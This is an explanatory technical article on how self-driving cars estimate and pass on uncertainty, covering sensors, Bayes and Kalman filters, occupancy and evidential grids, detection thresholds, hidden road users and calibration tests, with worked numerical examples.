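# How self-driving cars represent uncertainty, and how their failures differ from human driving errors

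## What a self-driving car must know and cannot observe directly

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a trip. Many times a second, it must estimate what surrounds the car and what will happen next, using the car's sensors and often a stored map. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States of cars with nobody at the wheel. The company reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles that way by August 2026. Other companies, including Tesla, sell cars that steer and brake by themselves while a human supervises.

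A self-driving car traveling at 20 miles per hour, or about nine meters per second, comes up behind a delivery van parked at the right-hand curb near a school. A child may be standing just beyond the van, about to cross. The car's sensors measure the light coming off the van, the distance to points on its rear doors, its speed relative to the car, and the car's own motion. From these measurements, software has to infer that the points belong to one object, that the object is a van, that it is parked and not waiting in traffic, and that the lane beside it is clear. The sensors supply no data about the patch of road just beyond the van. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) also distinguishes measured from inferred quantities. It classes free space, pedestrian intent and collision risk as inferred, and argues that inference is usually what fails in bad weather or unfamiliar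 conditions.

Other vehicles and objects routinely block a self-driving car's view. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, and found that about 30% of road users are completely unobservable at any given moment. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) list three collisions with hidden road users that Waymo reported in 2023 and 2024: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a turning vehicle behind an SUV. They add that the human drivers involved also failed to avoid the collisions.

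### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each color reaches each pixel, so it can capture the text on a sign or the color of a traffic light. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from cues such as apparent size. In an unfamiliar scene, the estimate can be badly wrong while the software's confidence score stays high.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. The result is a precise three-dimensional outline of the van, without its color or lettering. Rain and fog scatter the beam, and in experiments cited in the sensor survey, the chance of detecting a distant object fell well below 50%.

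Radar does the same with radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. It works far better in fog than the other two, but it measures direction imprecisely. A good current unit separates objects about one degree apart, which at 100 meters is more than the width of a person. Echoes that bounce off walls or other vehicles can also produce detections of objects that do not exist.

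Companies disagree about how many types of sensors a car needs. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views out to 500 meters (Waymo, 2024). Waymo (2026) also describes microphones that pick up sirens before the vehicle comes into view. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and kept only cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports Elon Musk's objection that lidar costs too much, and critics' reply that a single type of sensor has no backup. Waymo now says its mileage has settled the argument in favor of several types. That mileage is good evidence that Waymo's combination can work, but weaker evidence that cameras alone cannot, since Waymo has not run its service with cameras alone.

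The dispute hardly matters for the child behind the van, because the van's steel body blocks the direct view of all three sensors. A detailed map can give the position of the curb and the crosswalk, but it doesn't show who is standing there now.

### From sensor data to a path

The traditional, modular design splits the work into a chain of separate programs. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages. Detection finds the objects in the latest sensor data and puts a labeled box around each. Tracking links those boxes over time into a track, the record of one object's positions and estimated velocity. Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future, and planning picks a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions. Finally, control turns the path into commands to the steering and brakes. If the child steps out, detection puts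 a box around her, tracking estimates that she is moving left at a meter or two per second, prediction extends her track across the car's lane, and planning picks a lower speed so that the car brakes.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can inspect each stage separately. After a near miss, they can check whether the detector found the child late or the planner responded badly. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that they can also replace one stage without changing the others. The drawback is that each stage passes its mistakes to the next, usually with only a simplified version of the information it had. In the sensor survey's example, a one-degree misalignment between a camera and a lidar puts their positions for the same object 1.75 meters apart at a range of 100 meters. Software may then match a pedestrian in the image with the wrong cluster of laser points. The tracker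 reports a precise but false position, the predictor bases a narrow forecast on it, and the planner accepts an unsafe gap.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one neural network that maps sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and braking. Developers train the whole network together, using errors in the final path to correct every earlier layer. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's driving software, wrote in a post quoted by Teslarati that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (gradients are the corrections that training applies). Developers don't have to decide in advance to represent a child as a box. But engineers could inspect the boxes, and Stratil and colleagues count losing them as a serious obstacle to validating such a system.

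Few real systems are pure examples of either. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many networks with that label keep internal stages and train them toward a common goal. Waymo's current design is one such hybrid. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end but also has it output explicit objects and road elements, and a separate program on the car checks every proposed path before the car follows it. That program can reject a path that would hit a child who appears in the estimate, but it has much less information to act on if the estimate omits her.

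### People who are missing from the estimate

Neither modular nor end-to-end designs represent a hidden child by default. A modular system starts from detections, so it has no box, track or forecast for a child its sensors haven't registered. An end-to-end network could learn to slow down beside parked vans by imitating drivers who do, but common training practices discourage it from explicitly representing hidden people, even people it has already seen. Papais and colleagues point out that developers normally delete annotated boxes containing no lidar returns, and that the standard nuScenes scoring counts a prediction about a hidden person as a false alarm.

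Their own network keeps a record of each road user after losing sight of them. Its detection score for hidden road users rose from 0 to 0.249, where 1 would mean detecting all of them without false alarms. The average gap between its planned path and the human driver's actual path shrank from 0.61 to 0.54 meters. These gains are modest, and the researchers had to reconstruct many of the hidden positions by interpolation. The method also covers only people the sensors have already detected, so it can't account for a child who was already hidden when the car turned into the street.

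Nyberg and colleagues address road users whom the sensors have never registered. Their planner keeps a set of all the positions and speeds that a hidden road user could have, and removes those that new observations rule out. For example, if a stretch of road has been in view and empty for two seconds, nobody can have just come through it. The planner picks a speed suited to the likely case, in which nobody appears, but only if the car could still stop should someone appear. In simulation, this guaranteed that the car avoided a collision, provided that it perceived everything in plain view perfectly and that hidden road users obeyed the traffic rules. The second condition is more realistic for a turning car than for a child running into the road.

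If a planner braked for every pedestrian who might be there, the car could not make progress. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) therefore uses vision-language models, which are networks that interpret images and text together, to try to identify the hidden road users whose presence would force a significant change of path.

### Terms for the car's estimate and its doubts

A self-driving car's world model is its estimate of what surrounds it and how those surroundings will change. On the school street, the model includes the van, the curb, the open lane and, in a good design, an area marked as unknown. One common format is the occupancy grid, a map of small cells, each storing the probability that it is occupied. The cells hidden behind the van should have intermediate probabilities.

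Researchers also use "world model" to mean a neural network that generates possible futures of a scene, often as video. "Generative world model" is the clearer name for this. Waymo (2026) announced one, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces artificial camera and lidar data for simulated scenes, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. Such a model could generate the school street a thousand times, with and without the child, to test the driving software.

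A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the car's surroundings, given everything the car has sensed so far. A simple belief with only two possibilities might assign 2% to a child being behind a van and 98% to nobody being there. If a camera then detects a pair of shoes beneath the bumper, the probability of a child should jump, and a formula called Bayes' rule determines by how much.

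A self-driving car can be uncertain for different reasons. Suppose a child is standing in full view at the curb, looking at her phone. She may step out or she may wait, and even with a perfect model of the street, the car could not be sure which. This is outcome uncertainty (aleatoric, in the literature). Now suppose she is riding a kind of scooter that barely appears in the training data, so the software has little basis for predicting her speed. This is model uncertainty (epistemic), and more training examples would reduce it. The distinction matters because a planner can allow for outcome uncertainty by leaving more room, but when model uncertainty is high, the probabilities themselves are less reliable.

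A car's software is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a 2% chance of a hidden child on each of 1,000 streets, there should be a child on about 20 of them. (Engineers also use "calibration" to mean aligning sensors.) Good calibration alone does not make a car safe. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most likely future, here an empty road, is often not the one that should determine the car's speed. It also argues that recalibration cannot recover a hazard that the model has left out entirely.

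An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the system was trained on, such as a van lying on its side across the lane. Such inputs usually arise by accident, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, intended to make a model err. For instance, a printed pattern on a van's rear doors can cause a detector to miss the van, while a person sees a van with an odd sticker. Either kind of input can cause a component-level failure, which is an error by one model, without affecting the drive. For example, the detector may lose a child for a tenth of a second while the tracker bridges the gap. If the error makes the car brake late, it becomes a system-level failure.

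### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Levels 1 and 2 are called driver assistance. At Level 3 the human may look away until the system signals them to take over. At Level 4 the system needs no human backup, but only within its operating domain, the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. Level 5 would remove that restriction. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4 and are driverless, meaning they operate with no human driver in the car.

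Tesla says its own taxi service has driven 1 million miles unsupervised (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Customers' cars still need a supervising driver, and Tesla has delayed changing that until the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside Robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

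Results from supervised systems do not carry straight over to driverless ones, or the reverse. If supervised software fails to slow for a child and an alert driver brakes, no crash enters the records. If the driver is looking at a phone instead, the records include a crash that software and human caused together. A low crash rate under supervision therefore does not establish that the software could drive alone, nor does a high one establish how a purpose-built driverless car would perform. Waymo goes further and calls the upgrade from driver assistance to full autonomy "a false summit", though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Findings about components transfer better; fog, for example, scatters a laser beam in the same way whoever is responsible for the car.

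### Different in kind, or only in frequency

A collision very similar to the van scene happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators, describes a nine-year-old who got out of a car in a stopped queue and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. A driverless Waymo coming the other way at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone braked, struck her and stopped. She reported minor injuries.

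Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the speed to under 6 miles per hour before contact. In the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the car had been appropriately cautious beforehand, given the drop-off hour, the school and the other children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A parent who knew that street might already have been driving at 10 miles per hour before anyone appeared. Waymo's comparison leaves this out because it puts the imagined human in the same situation as the car. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) accepts that the machine probably reacts faster but doubts that this is all that matters.

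The general question is whether machine failures differ from human errors in kind or only in frequency. If they differ only in frequency, comparing crashes per mile mostly answers it. If they differ in kind, a fleet could crash less often than people do and still fail in places that an attentive driver would find easy, and other road users would have little experience to help them anticipate those failures. Answering this requires separating failures that a human would share, failures that a human would avoid, and errors that software does not make, such as drunk driving. One crash can involve more than one of these, as in Santa Monica, where any driver would have seen the girl late but some would not have been driving at 17 mph.

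## How the software computes and passes on probabilities

Whether a self-driving car slows beside a parked van depends partly on the probability its software assigns to someone stepping out from behind the van, and partly on whether that probability reaches the planner. The textbook way to compute this probability is the Bayes filter, which updates probabilities each time new sensor data arrive. Real cars use approximations because the exact version is far too slow, and many of these approximations discard some of the uncertainty.

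### Predict, then update

A Bayes filter needs two models. The motion model gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the surroundings go from state s to state s′ while the car takes action a. The sensor model gives P(z | s′), the probability of getting sensor reading z when the true state is s′. The filter also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that a reading depends only on the state at that moment.

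In the predict step, the filter moves its old belief b forward in time. Several old states could have led to s′, so it adds up their contributions:

predicted(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over every state s

The update step brings in the new reading. The probability that s′ is true and the sensor returns z equals P(z | s′) · predicted(s′). By the definition of conditional probability, it also equals P(s′ | z) · P(z). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(z) gives Bayes' rule:

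new b(s′) = P(z | s′) · predicted(s′) / P(z)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all states, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

This example starts with the 2% chance of a child behind the van and uses some invented figures. Over the next second, a child who is there has a 10% chance of walking away, and if nobody is there, a child has a 1% chance of arriving. The predict step gives 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8%. The camera then detects shoes under the bumper, which it does 60% of the time when a child is there and 1% of the time when nobody is (because of a bottle, say). The update step gives 0.6 × 0.028 / (0.6 × 0.028 + 0.01 × 0.972), or about 63%. If the camera had not detected shoes, the probability would have fallen to about 1.1%.

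After each cycle the software can discard the raw data, because the belief already sums up everything useful in them. This holds only if both models are right. If the sensor model is wrong, its error enters the belief, and the next cycle starts from that incorrect belief.

### Occupancy grids and repeated evidence

In an occupancy grid, the state is a list of which cells are full and which are empty. A car's grid usually has around half a million cells (Porębski, 2022, *Occupancy grid environmental modeling for automotive applications*), so an exact belief would need a probability for each of 2^500,000 combinations. Software therefore treats the cells as independent and runs a very small Bayes filter in each one.

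With only two states per cell, the arithmetic becomes simple. Dividing the update equation for "occupied" by the one for "free" cancels P(z), and leaves a rule about odds, p / (1 − p): the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reading. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the reading

The "log-odds of the reading" come from an inverse sensor model, which gives the probability that a cell is occupied based on one reading alone. A lidar return raises the probability for the cell it came from and lowers it for the cells the beam crossed on the way. Each cell's update takes only one addition, so the inexpensive processors in ordinary cars can handle it.

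Suppose a cell starts at a probability of 0.5, so its log-odds are zero, and three readings each imply 0.7. Each reading adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds. The total is 2.54, which converts back to a probability of about 0.93.

That is correct if the three readings are independent. Now suppose that a wet patch of road reflects the laser beam and causes the same false return in all three scans. The second and third scans add no new information, so the probability should stay at 0.7. But the formula counts every scan as new evidence, so the grid's probability still rises to 0.93. After ten such scans, which take one second at ten scans per second, it reaches 0.9998.

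Porębski acknowledges that ignoring such dependencies quickly makes grids overconfident. The usual remedy is decay, in which the software pulls every cell back toward 0.5 between updates. If the decay has a time constant of one second, a cell at 0.93 falls to about 0.66 after a second without new readings. This limits how far repeated evidence can build up, but it also erases good evidence, such as accurate readings of a parked car that a bus has since blocked from view.

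### No information and conflicting information

A grid cell may have an occupancy probability of 0.5 because no sensor has ever measured it, or because lidar indicates an obstacle where radar indicates open road. An unmeasured cell is a reason to slow down until it comes into view, but disagreement between sensors suggests that one is wrong or that something unusual is there, and a better view may not resolve it.

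Evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, represents not knowing separately, as "occupied or free". It divides one unit of "mass" among this category, "occupied" and "free". The mass on "occupied" gives a lower bound for the probability of an obstacle, and adding the mass on "occupied or free" gives an upper bound.

Suppose lidar assigns 0.7 to "occupied" and radar assigns 0.7 to "free", each leaving 0.3 undecided. To combine them, the software multiplies each lidar mass by each radar mass. "Occupied" gets 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, "free" also gets 0.21, and the undecided part gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The remaining 0.49 comes from multiplying lidar's "occupied" by radar's "free", which cannot both be true. Dempster's rule removes this conflict and scales the other three values up to a total of 1.

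| Cell | Mass on occupied | Mass on free | Undecided | Bounds for "occupied" | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never measured | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Evenly split evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lidar against radar, as above | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.5 |

Richter, in *Multi-Sensor Environment Perception for Automated Vehicles with Semantic Evidential Grid Maps*, applies two separate measures to grid cells, nonspecificity and discord. An unmeasured cell has a nonspecificity of about 1.58 and a discord of zero, while a cell with evenly split evidence has a nonspecificity of zero and a discord of 1.

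In evidence theory, Dempster's rule fails when two sources contradict each other completely, because the conflict takes up all the mass and the rule would have to divide by zero. Porębski handles this by resetting the cell to "undecided", which makes it look the same as a cell that nobody has measured. Other combination rules avoid this but require more computation, and researchers still disagree about which is right.

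The same method helps the software track motion. A single lidar return shows that something is there, but not whether it is a post or a person. Steyer (2021), in *Grid-Based Object Tracking*, uses the states free, static and dynamic, so the software can put mass on "static or dynamic" until later scans separate them. Each cell also holds particles, which are guesses at a position and velocity. The software keeps and duplicates the particles that match new measurements.

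### Tracking people and vehicles

Most planners also need objects, because traffic rules apply to pedestrians and cars, not grid cells. Richter points out that an object list shows where things are but contains no explicit information about where nothing is. A location with no listed object may be clear road or a place the sensors couldn't see. Steyer criticizes systems in which each sensor produces its own object list and software merges the lists later, because most of the raw measurements are gone by then. His design first fuses the sensor data in a grid, then groups moving cells into objects.

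Once there are objects, the standard tool for following them is the Kalman filter. It is a Bayes filter that describes the belief about each quantity with a bell curve, so it stores only a mean and a variance (plus covariances that link position to velocity). Suppose the child has stepped out and is walking across the lane. From her last position and speed, the filter predicts that she is now 2.0 meters from the curb, with a standard deviation of 0.4 meters. Lidar measures 2.5 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter weights the measurement by

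gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + measurement variance) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

and moves its estimate 80% of the way to the measurement, to 2.4 meters. The variance shrinks to (1 − 0.8) × 0.16 = 0.032, a standard deviation of 18 centimeters. She was farther along than predicted, so the filter also raises its estimate of her speed.

The formula for the new variance doesn't include the distance between the prediction and the measurement. If lidar had put her five meters from the prediction, the filter would have moved its estimate by four meters and still reported a standard deviation of 18 centimeters. Trackers therefore first check whether a detection could plausibly belong to a track. In this example, the expected spread between prediction and measurement is about 0.45 meters, so a half-meter gap is normal, but a five-meter gap is large enough to reject the detection.

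When several people are in view, the tracker has to match detections to tracks. It typically picks the pairing with the smallest total distance and treats it as certain. If two children pass close to each other, the tracker may swap them, and each child's velocity is then calculated partly from the other's movements. The bell curves do not widen to reflect the possible swap. A tracker can keep several pairings open instead, but three children and three detections allow six pairings per frame, or about 60 million combinations after ten frames, so the software has to discard all but a few.

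When a detection matches no existing track, the software starts a new one, with no history from which to estimate speed. Resetting a track also removes that history. This happened in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the software repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's tracking history.

### Class scores and possible paths

The detector also assigns each object a class. A network computes a raw score for every class on its list, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

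These percentages look like probabilities, but they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 67%, 24% and 9%, even though such low scores may mean that the object resembles none of the three. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) notes that such percentages often don't match the actual chance of being right. Engineers can rescale the scores, compare several separately trained networks (an ensemble), or use conformal prediction to produce a set of labels that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate.

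The predictor uses an object's class because different objects move differently. A pedestrian, unlike a truck, can turn on the spot. For a child at the curb, a good predictor returns several paths with weights, perhaps 80% that she waits, 15% that she walks across and 5% that she runs. A single bell curve would represent these paths badly, because its mean would put her slightly out into the road, where she is unlikely to stop, and its width would not distinguish waiting from running. The weights express outcome uncertainty, and their accuracy is limited by the training data for people like her.

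Predictors can also forecast occupancy on a grid. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a public challenge that Waymo set in 2022 to predict, from one second of history, which cells road users will occupy over the next eight seconds and how that occupancy will move. Such a forecast doesn't need a fixed number of paths. But a 50% probability in each of two cells could mean that one child will go left or right, or that two children may each appear, and a planner would treat these cases differently.

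According to Nyberg and colleagues, many planners simplify further by considering only the most likely way a scene will develop, because predictors have become good at finding it. For the child at the curb, such a planner would consider only the possibility that she waits.

### Planning with a belief

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the mathematical ideal for acting under this kind of uncertainty. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the motion and sensor models from the Bayes filter, a starting belief, and a reward for each action in each state. For a car, the rewards would include a large penalty for a collision and small ones for delay and hard braking. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy that assigns an action to every possible belief to maximize the expected total reward.

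A POMDP assigns value to actions that gather information. For example, moving half a meter to the left before passing the van is a small adjustment that lets the cameras see more of the road behind it. A planner that uses only the most likely state assigns no value to this extra view, because in that state nobody is behind the van.

The size of the calculation is a problem. Suppose the car can choose among five accelerations at each step, and each choice can lead to ten different observations. Looking six steps ahead then means considering 50^6 branches, or about 16 billion. Actual accelerations and observations vary continuously, so the real number of possibilities is even larger.

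Practical solvers sample only some of the branches. Nyberg and colleagues object that sampling handles rare events poorly and that these solvers struggle to produce smooth driving. For example, if there is a 3% chance of a pedestrian and the planner samples 50 futures, there is a 22% chance that none of them includes the pedestrian. The planner then acts as if the road were certainly empty, and a tenth of a second later it may draw a different sample and brake.

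### Discounting an unreliable camera

Cameras cause a further difficulty because the Bayes filter requires the probability of a particular reading in a given state, and nobody can write down the probability of every possible image of a red light. Schäfers and colleagues instead use an image classifier, which takes an image and returns probabilities for red and green. They use Bayes' rule to show that, if the states have equal prior probabilities, the filter can multiply its predicted belief by the classifier's output and rescale. If the classifier is perfect, the result is exactly the standard update.

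Classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers add a score u, between 0 and 1, for how unsure the classifier is. In most of their tests, they compute it by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. One version of the method ignores the camera whenever u exceeds a threshold, typically 0.1. Another blends the classifier's output with an even split, giving the even split proportionally more weight as u rises, and ignores the camera completely once u reaches 0.5.

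Suppose the software assigns a 60% probability to a light being green, and the classifier then gives 90% for green from a new image. If the software uses that output unchanged, the probability rises to 93%. If u, the weight given to an even 50% guess, is 0.4, the blended output is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the probability rises to only 81%. If the software ignores the image, the probability stays at 60%. A planner that needs near certainty before entering the intersection would then wait for another image.

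The researchers tested this in small simulated problems, including an intersection where a car must identify the color of the traffic light by camera and listen for an ambulance. On clean images, the planner that used the classifier's output without adjustment scored −3.57, close to the −3.32 of a planner that was given the color of the light. A planner that ignored the camera scored −15.4. The two more cautious planners scored slightly lower than the unadjusted one, −4.11 for the blended version and −4.47 for the threshold version, because they sometimes discarded good images.

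The researchers then replaced some of the images with noisy ones. All three versions still performed well in the other test problems, which involved flowers and a frozen lake. Their performance dropped more at the intersection, because the classifier often misread noisy traffic lights while its doubt score stayed low, so the software did not apply the discount. The threshold version still beat the planner without a camera at every noise level. In the flower problem, throwing out doubtful images made results worse, apparently because narrowing 102 flower types to a few still provides useful information.

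So the method works when the vision model assigns low confidence to its errors. These problems had few states, and a street with thirty road users is much harder.

### Where doubt drops out

The planner in a modular system can't recover what the summaries from earlier stages leave out.

Fixed class lists are one reason the software mishandles unfamiliar objects. The detection task in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, has ten object classes. Steyer uses car, truck, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle and "other". Shi and colleagues list things that fit such categories badly, including overturned vehicles, two-section trailers, gravel and garbage. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the listed classes, so an overturned truck may be labeled a car with low confidence, or fall below the detection threshold for every class. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026)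 says the software may misclassify an unfamiliar object, treat it as an obstacle to be safe, or miss it. Grids handle such objects better because they can mark a cell as occupied without classifying what is in it. The survey by Shi and colleagues mentions a grid-based network that detected disabled road users without having learned them as a category. However, grids take more computation and give the predictor less information.

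Uncertainty is also lost when the detector passes on only the most likely class. If it gives 60% for a trash bag and 40% for a crouching child, the tracker may receive only "trash bag". The predictor then forecasts that the object will stay where it is, which is sensible for trash. A human driver who can't tell what the object is can still ease off the accelerator. The planner can't take that uncertainty into account because it never received the 40% probability of a child, so its error can differ in kind from a human driver's.

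A detector proposes many boxes for each image, most of them useless, and the software deletes those that score below a cutoff called the detection threshold. The threshold applies to each box separately, but the planner needs the probability that anyone at all is in the way. If four separate boxes each have a 4% chance of containing a person, and those chances are independent, there is about a 15% chance that at least one box contains a person, but a 5% threshold deletes all four.

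Pruning works the same way over time, when a tracker drops the less likely pairings or a predictor keeps only its best few paths. End-to-end networks also prune. Papais and colleagues built a network that remembers hidden road users, using three steps modeled on the Bayes filter, but they state that the quantities inside it are not calibrated probabilities. When the remembered version of a road user disagrees with the version based on the current image, the network keeps and refines the one with the higher confidence score, whereas a Bayes filter would weigh both.

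### Why a 3% chance can matter most

Comparing expected penalties shows how a threshold can affect a planner's decision. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 unit to the delay and discomfort of slowing down, and 1,000 units to hitting a pedestrian. Suppose also that slowing down would prevent the collision if a pedestrian is there. At a 3% chance of a pedestrian, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units, against 1 for slowing down. The planner should therefore slow down, as it should at any probability above 0.1%.

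If a 5% threshold between the detector and the planner filters out the pedestrian, the planner computes an expected cost of zero for keeping speed and does not slow down. This calculation is correct for the planner's input, but the threshold is too high. A 5% threshold would suit a hazard with only 20 times the cost of slowing down, and hitting a person has a far higher cost than that.

The most likely possibility may also be the least important. If there is a 40% chance that an object ahead is an empty plastic bag, and driving over a bag has a cost of 2 units, the expected cost is 0.8 units and the car should drive on. Although the bag is far more likely than the pedestrian, its expected cost is far lower.

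Chen and colleagues apply this idea in a system whose planner scores each path by a weighted sum of its length, duration, smoothness and collision risk. When an object's identity or position is uncertain, the software generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each, and estimates how much the score would improve if the true version were known. The car sends a request to a bigger, slower vision-language model on a remote server only when that improvement is large. In simulation, this halved the number of unnecessary requests compared with sending them at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successfully completed trips by more than 6%. However, the method can only compare the scenes it generates, so if none of them contains a pedestrian, it estimates zero gain from checking for one.

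### Missed hazards and false alarms

Although low probabilities can matter a lot, engineers use thresholds because most weak detections are false. Suppose a well-calibrated detector reports a possible pedestrian at 3% on 1,000 occasions. About 30 of these are people and 970 are shadows, signs or reflections. A car with a 5% threshold would ignore all 30 people, while one with a 2% threshold would react to all of them but also slow down unnecessarily 970 times.

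At the costs above, the lower threshold is better because it costs 1,000 units, compared with 30,000 for the higher one. But the cost of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Braking hard on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and if a car keeps doing it, its passengers and other drivers learn to expect false alarms. If each unnecessary stop cost more than 30 units on average, ignoring the 3% detections would be the better policy.

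Engineers can instead require a detection to appear in three consecutive frames before the software acts on it, which removes many one-frame errors. At ten frames per second, this delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 miles per hour travels 1.8 meters. The requirement also does little against errors that repeat, such as the reflection on the wet road.

A better detector reduces both missed people and false alarms by giving people higher scores and shadows lower ones. Without one, the car can still match its response to the probability that an object is a person. It might lift off the accelerator at 3%, brake gently at 20%, and brake hard at 80%. The response is then mild at low probabilities, where false alarms are common, but the detector has to pass on the probability. A threshold inside the detector sets the same balance between missed people and false alarms at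 every speed and on every road, even though a false alarm does much less harm on an empty school street than on a highway.

### Areas hidden from view

Sensors cannot measure the space behind a parked van, so the software has no weak detection there to keep or delete. The planner must still adopt a policy for that space, somewhere between ignoring it and stopping at every parked vehicle.

Training may not do much to improve what an occupancy network reports for space the sensors can't see. Shi and colleagues explain that a common benchmark for these networks labels each small block of space as free, occupied or unobserved, and scores the network only on the visible blocks. A developer who optimizes for that score gets no feedback on what the network reports for the unobserved ones.

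Nyberg and colleagues' planner works with the set of states that a hidden road user could be in, so it doesn't need probabilities. It also predicts what the car will be able to see a moment later, so the car doesn't have to brake now for a danger it may be able to rule out within the next few meters. The researchers contrast this with the common arrangement in which a planner proposes a path and a separate safety filter overrides it. That arrangement can prevent the same collisions, but often by braking suddenly where a planner that accounted for the filter wouldn't have to.

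Other methods estimate the probability that someone is in a hidden area. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) reviews several, including networks that infer what is in a hidden area from the behavior of visible road users. For example, if a driver in the next lane brakes for no apparent reason, there may be a pedestrian whom only that driver can see. Human drivers make the same inference. These estimates let the car drive faster where the risk is low, but they depend on training data in which hidden people are hard to label.

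Sets need no such data, only limits on how others can move, but the planner's safety guarantee holds only within those limits. With half a second to react and firm braking, a car needs about 10 meters to stop from 20 miles per hour and less than 4 meters from 10 miles per hour. If the planner assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second, a brisk walk, it may allow 20 miles per hour beside the van, and its guarantee then doesn't cover a child who runs out at 4 meters per second. Raising the limit to 4 meters per second covers the child, but it also makes the car slow down for parked vans on streets where no child has run out in years.

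## Tests of whether a system's stated uncertainty is accurate

A planner that slows down for a 3% chance of a pedestrian relies on that figure being well calibrated. Researchers test calibration by comparing many predictions with what was actually there. The software's estimates are often well calibrated in conditions like those its developers used for tuning, but less so when conditions change.

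### Calibration error, coverage and proper scores

Imagine a detector that draws 1,000 boxes. It gives 400 of them a confidence of 95%, but only 320 of those are correct, so it is right 80% of the time. It gives the other 600 a confidence of 60%, and 342 of those, or 57%, are correct. The expected calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the boxes:

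0.4 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.6 × |0.60 − 0.57| = 0.06 + 0.018 = 7.8%

The confidence scores that a detector gives its boxes take many values, so researchers sort them into bins and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of boxes. This average can understate the problem. If only 80% of the boxes scored at 95% confidence are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points, but the real chance of error is 20%, four times what a planner would allow for. A large number of accurately scored boxes at low confidence can also hide such a gap. The average includes only boxes that the detector draws, so a pedestrian the detector misses doesn't affect it.

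For positions and paths, the usual measure is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated region. A Kalman filter that estimates a child's position with a standard deviation of 18 centimeters implies that she is within about 35 centimeters of the estimate 95% of the time. If she is that close only 70% of the time, the filter is overconfident. Coverage means little without the region's size, because a region as big as the whole street would have perfect coverage.

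A detector can be well calibrated without being able to tell which boxes contain pedestrians. If 10% of its boxes contain one, it could give every box a confidence of 10% and have no calibration error. A proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability, can show this weakness. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. If boxes are right 80% of the time, stating 95% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825, while stating 80% gives 0.16. The detector that gives every box 10% would score 0.09, while one that gave 100% to every box with a pedestrian and 0% to the rest would score 0 on the same boxes.

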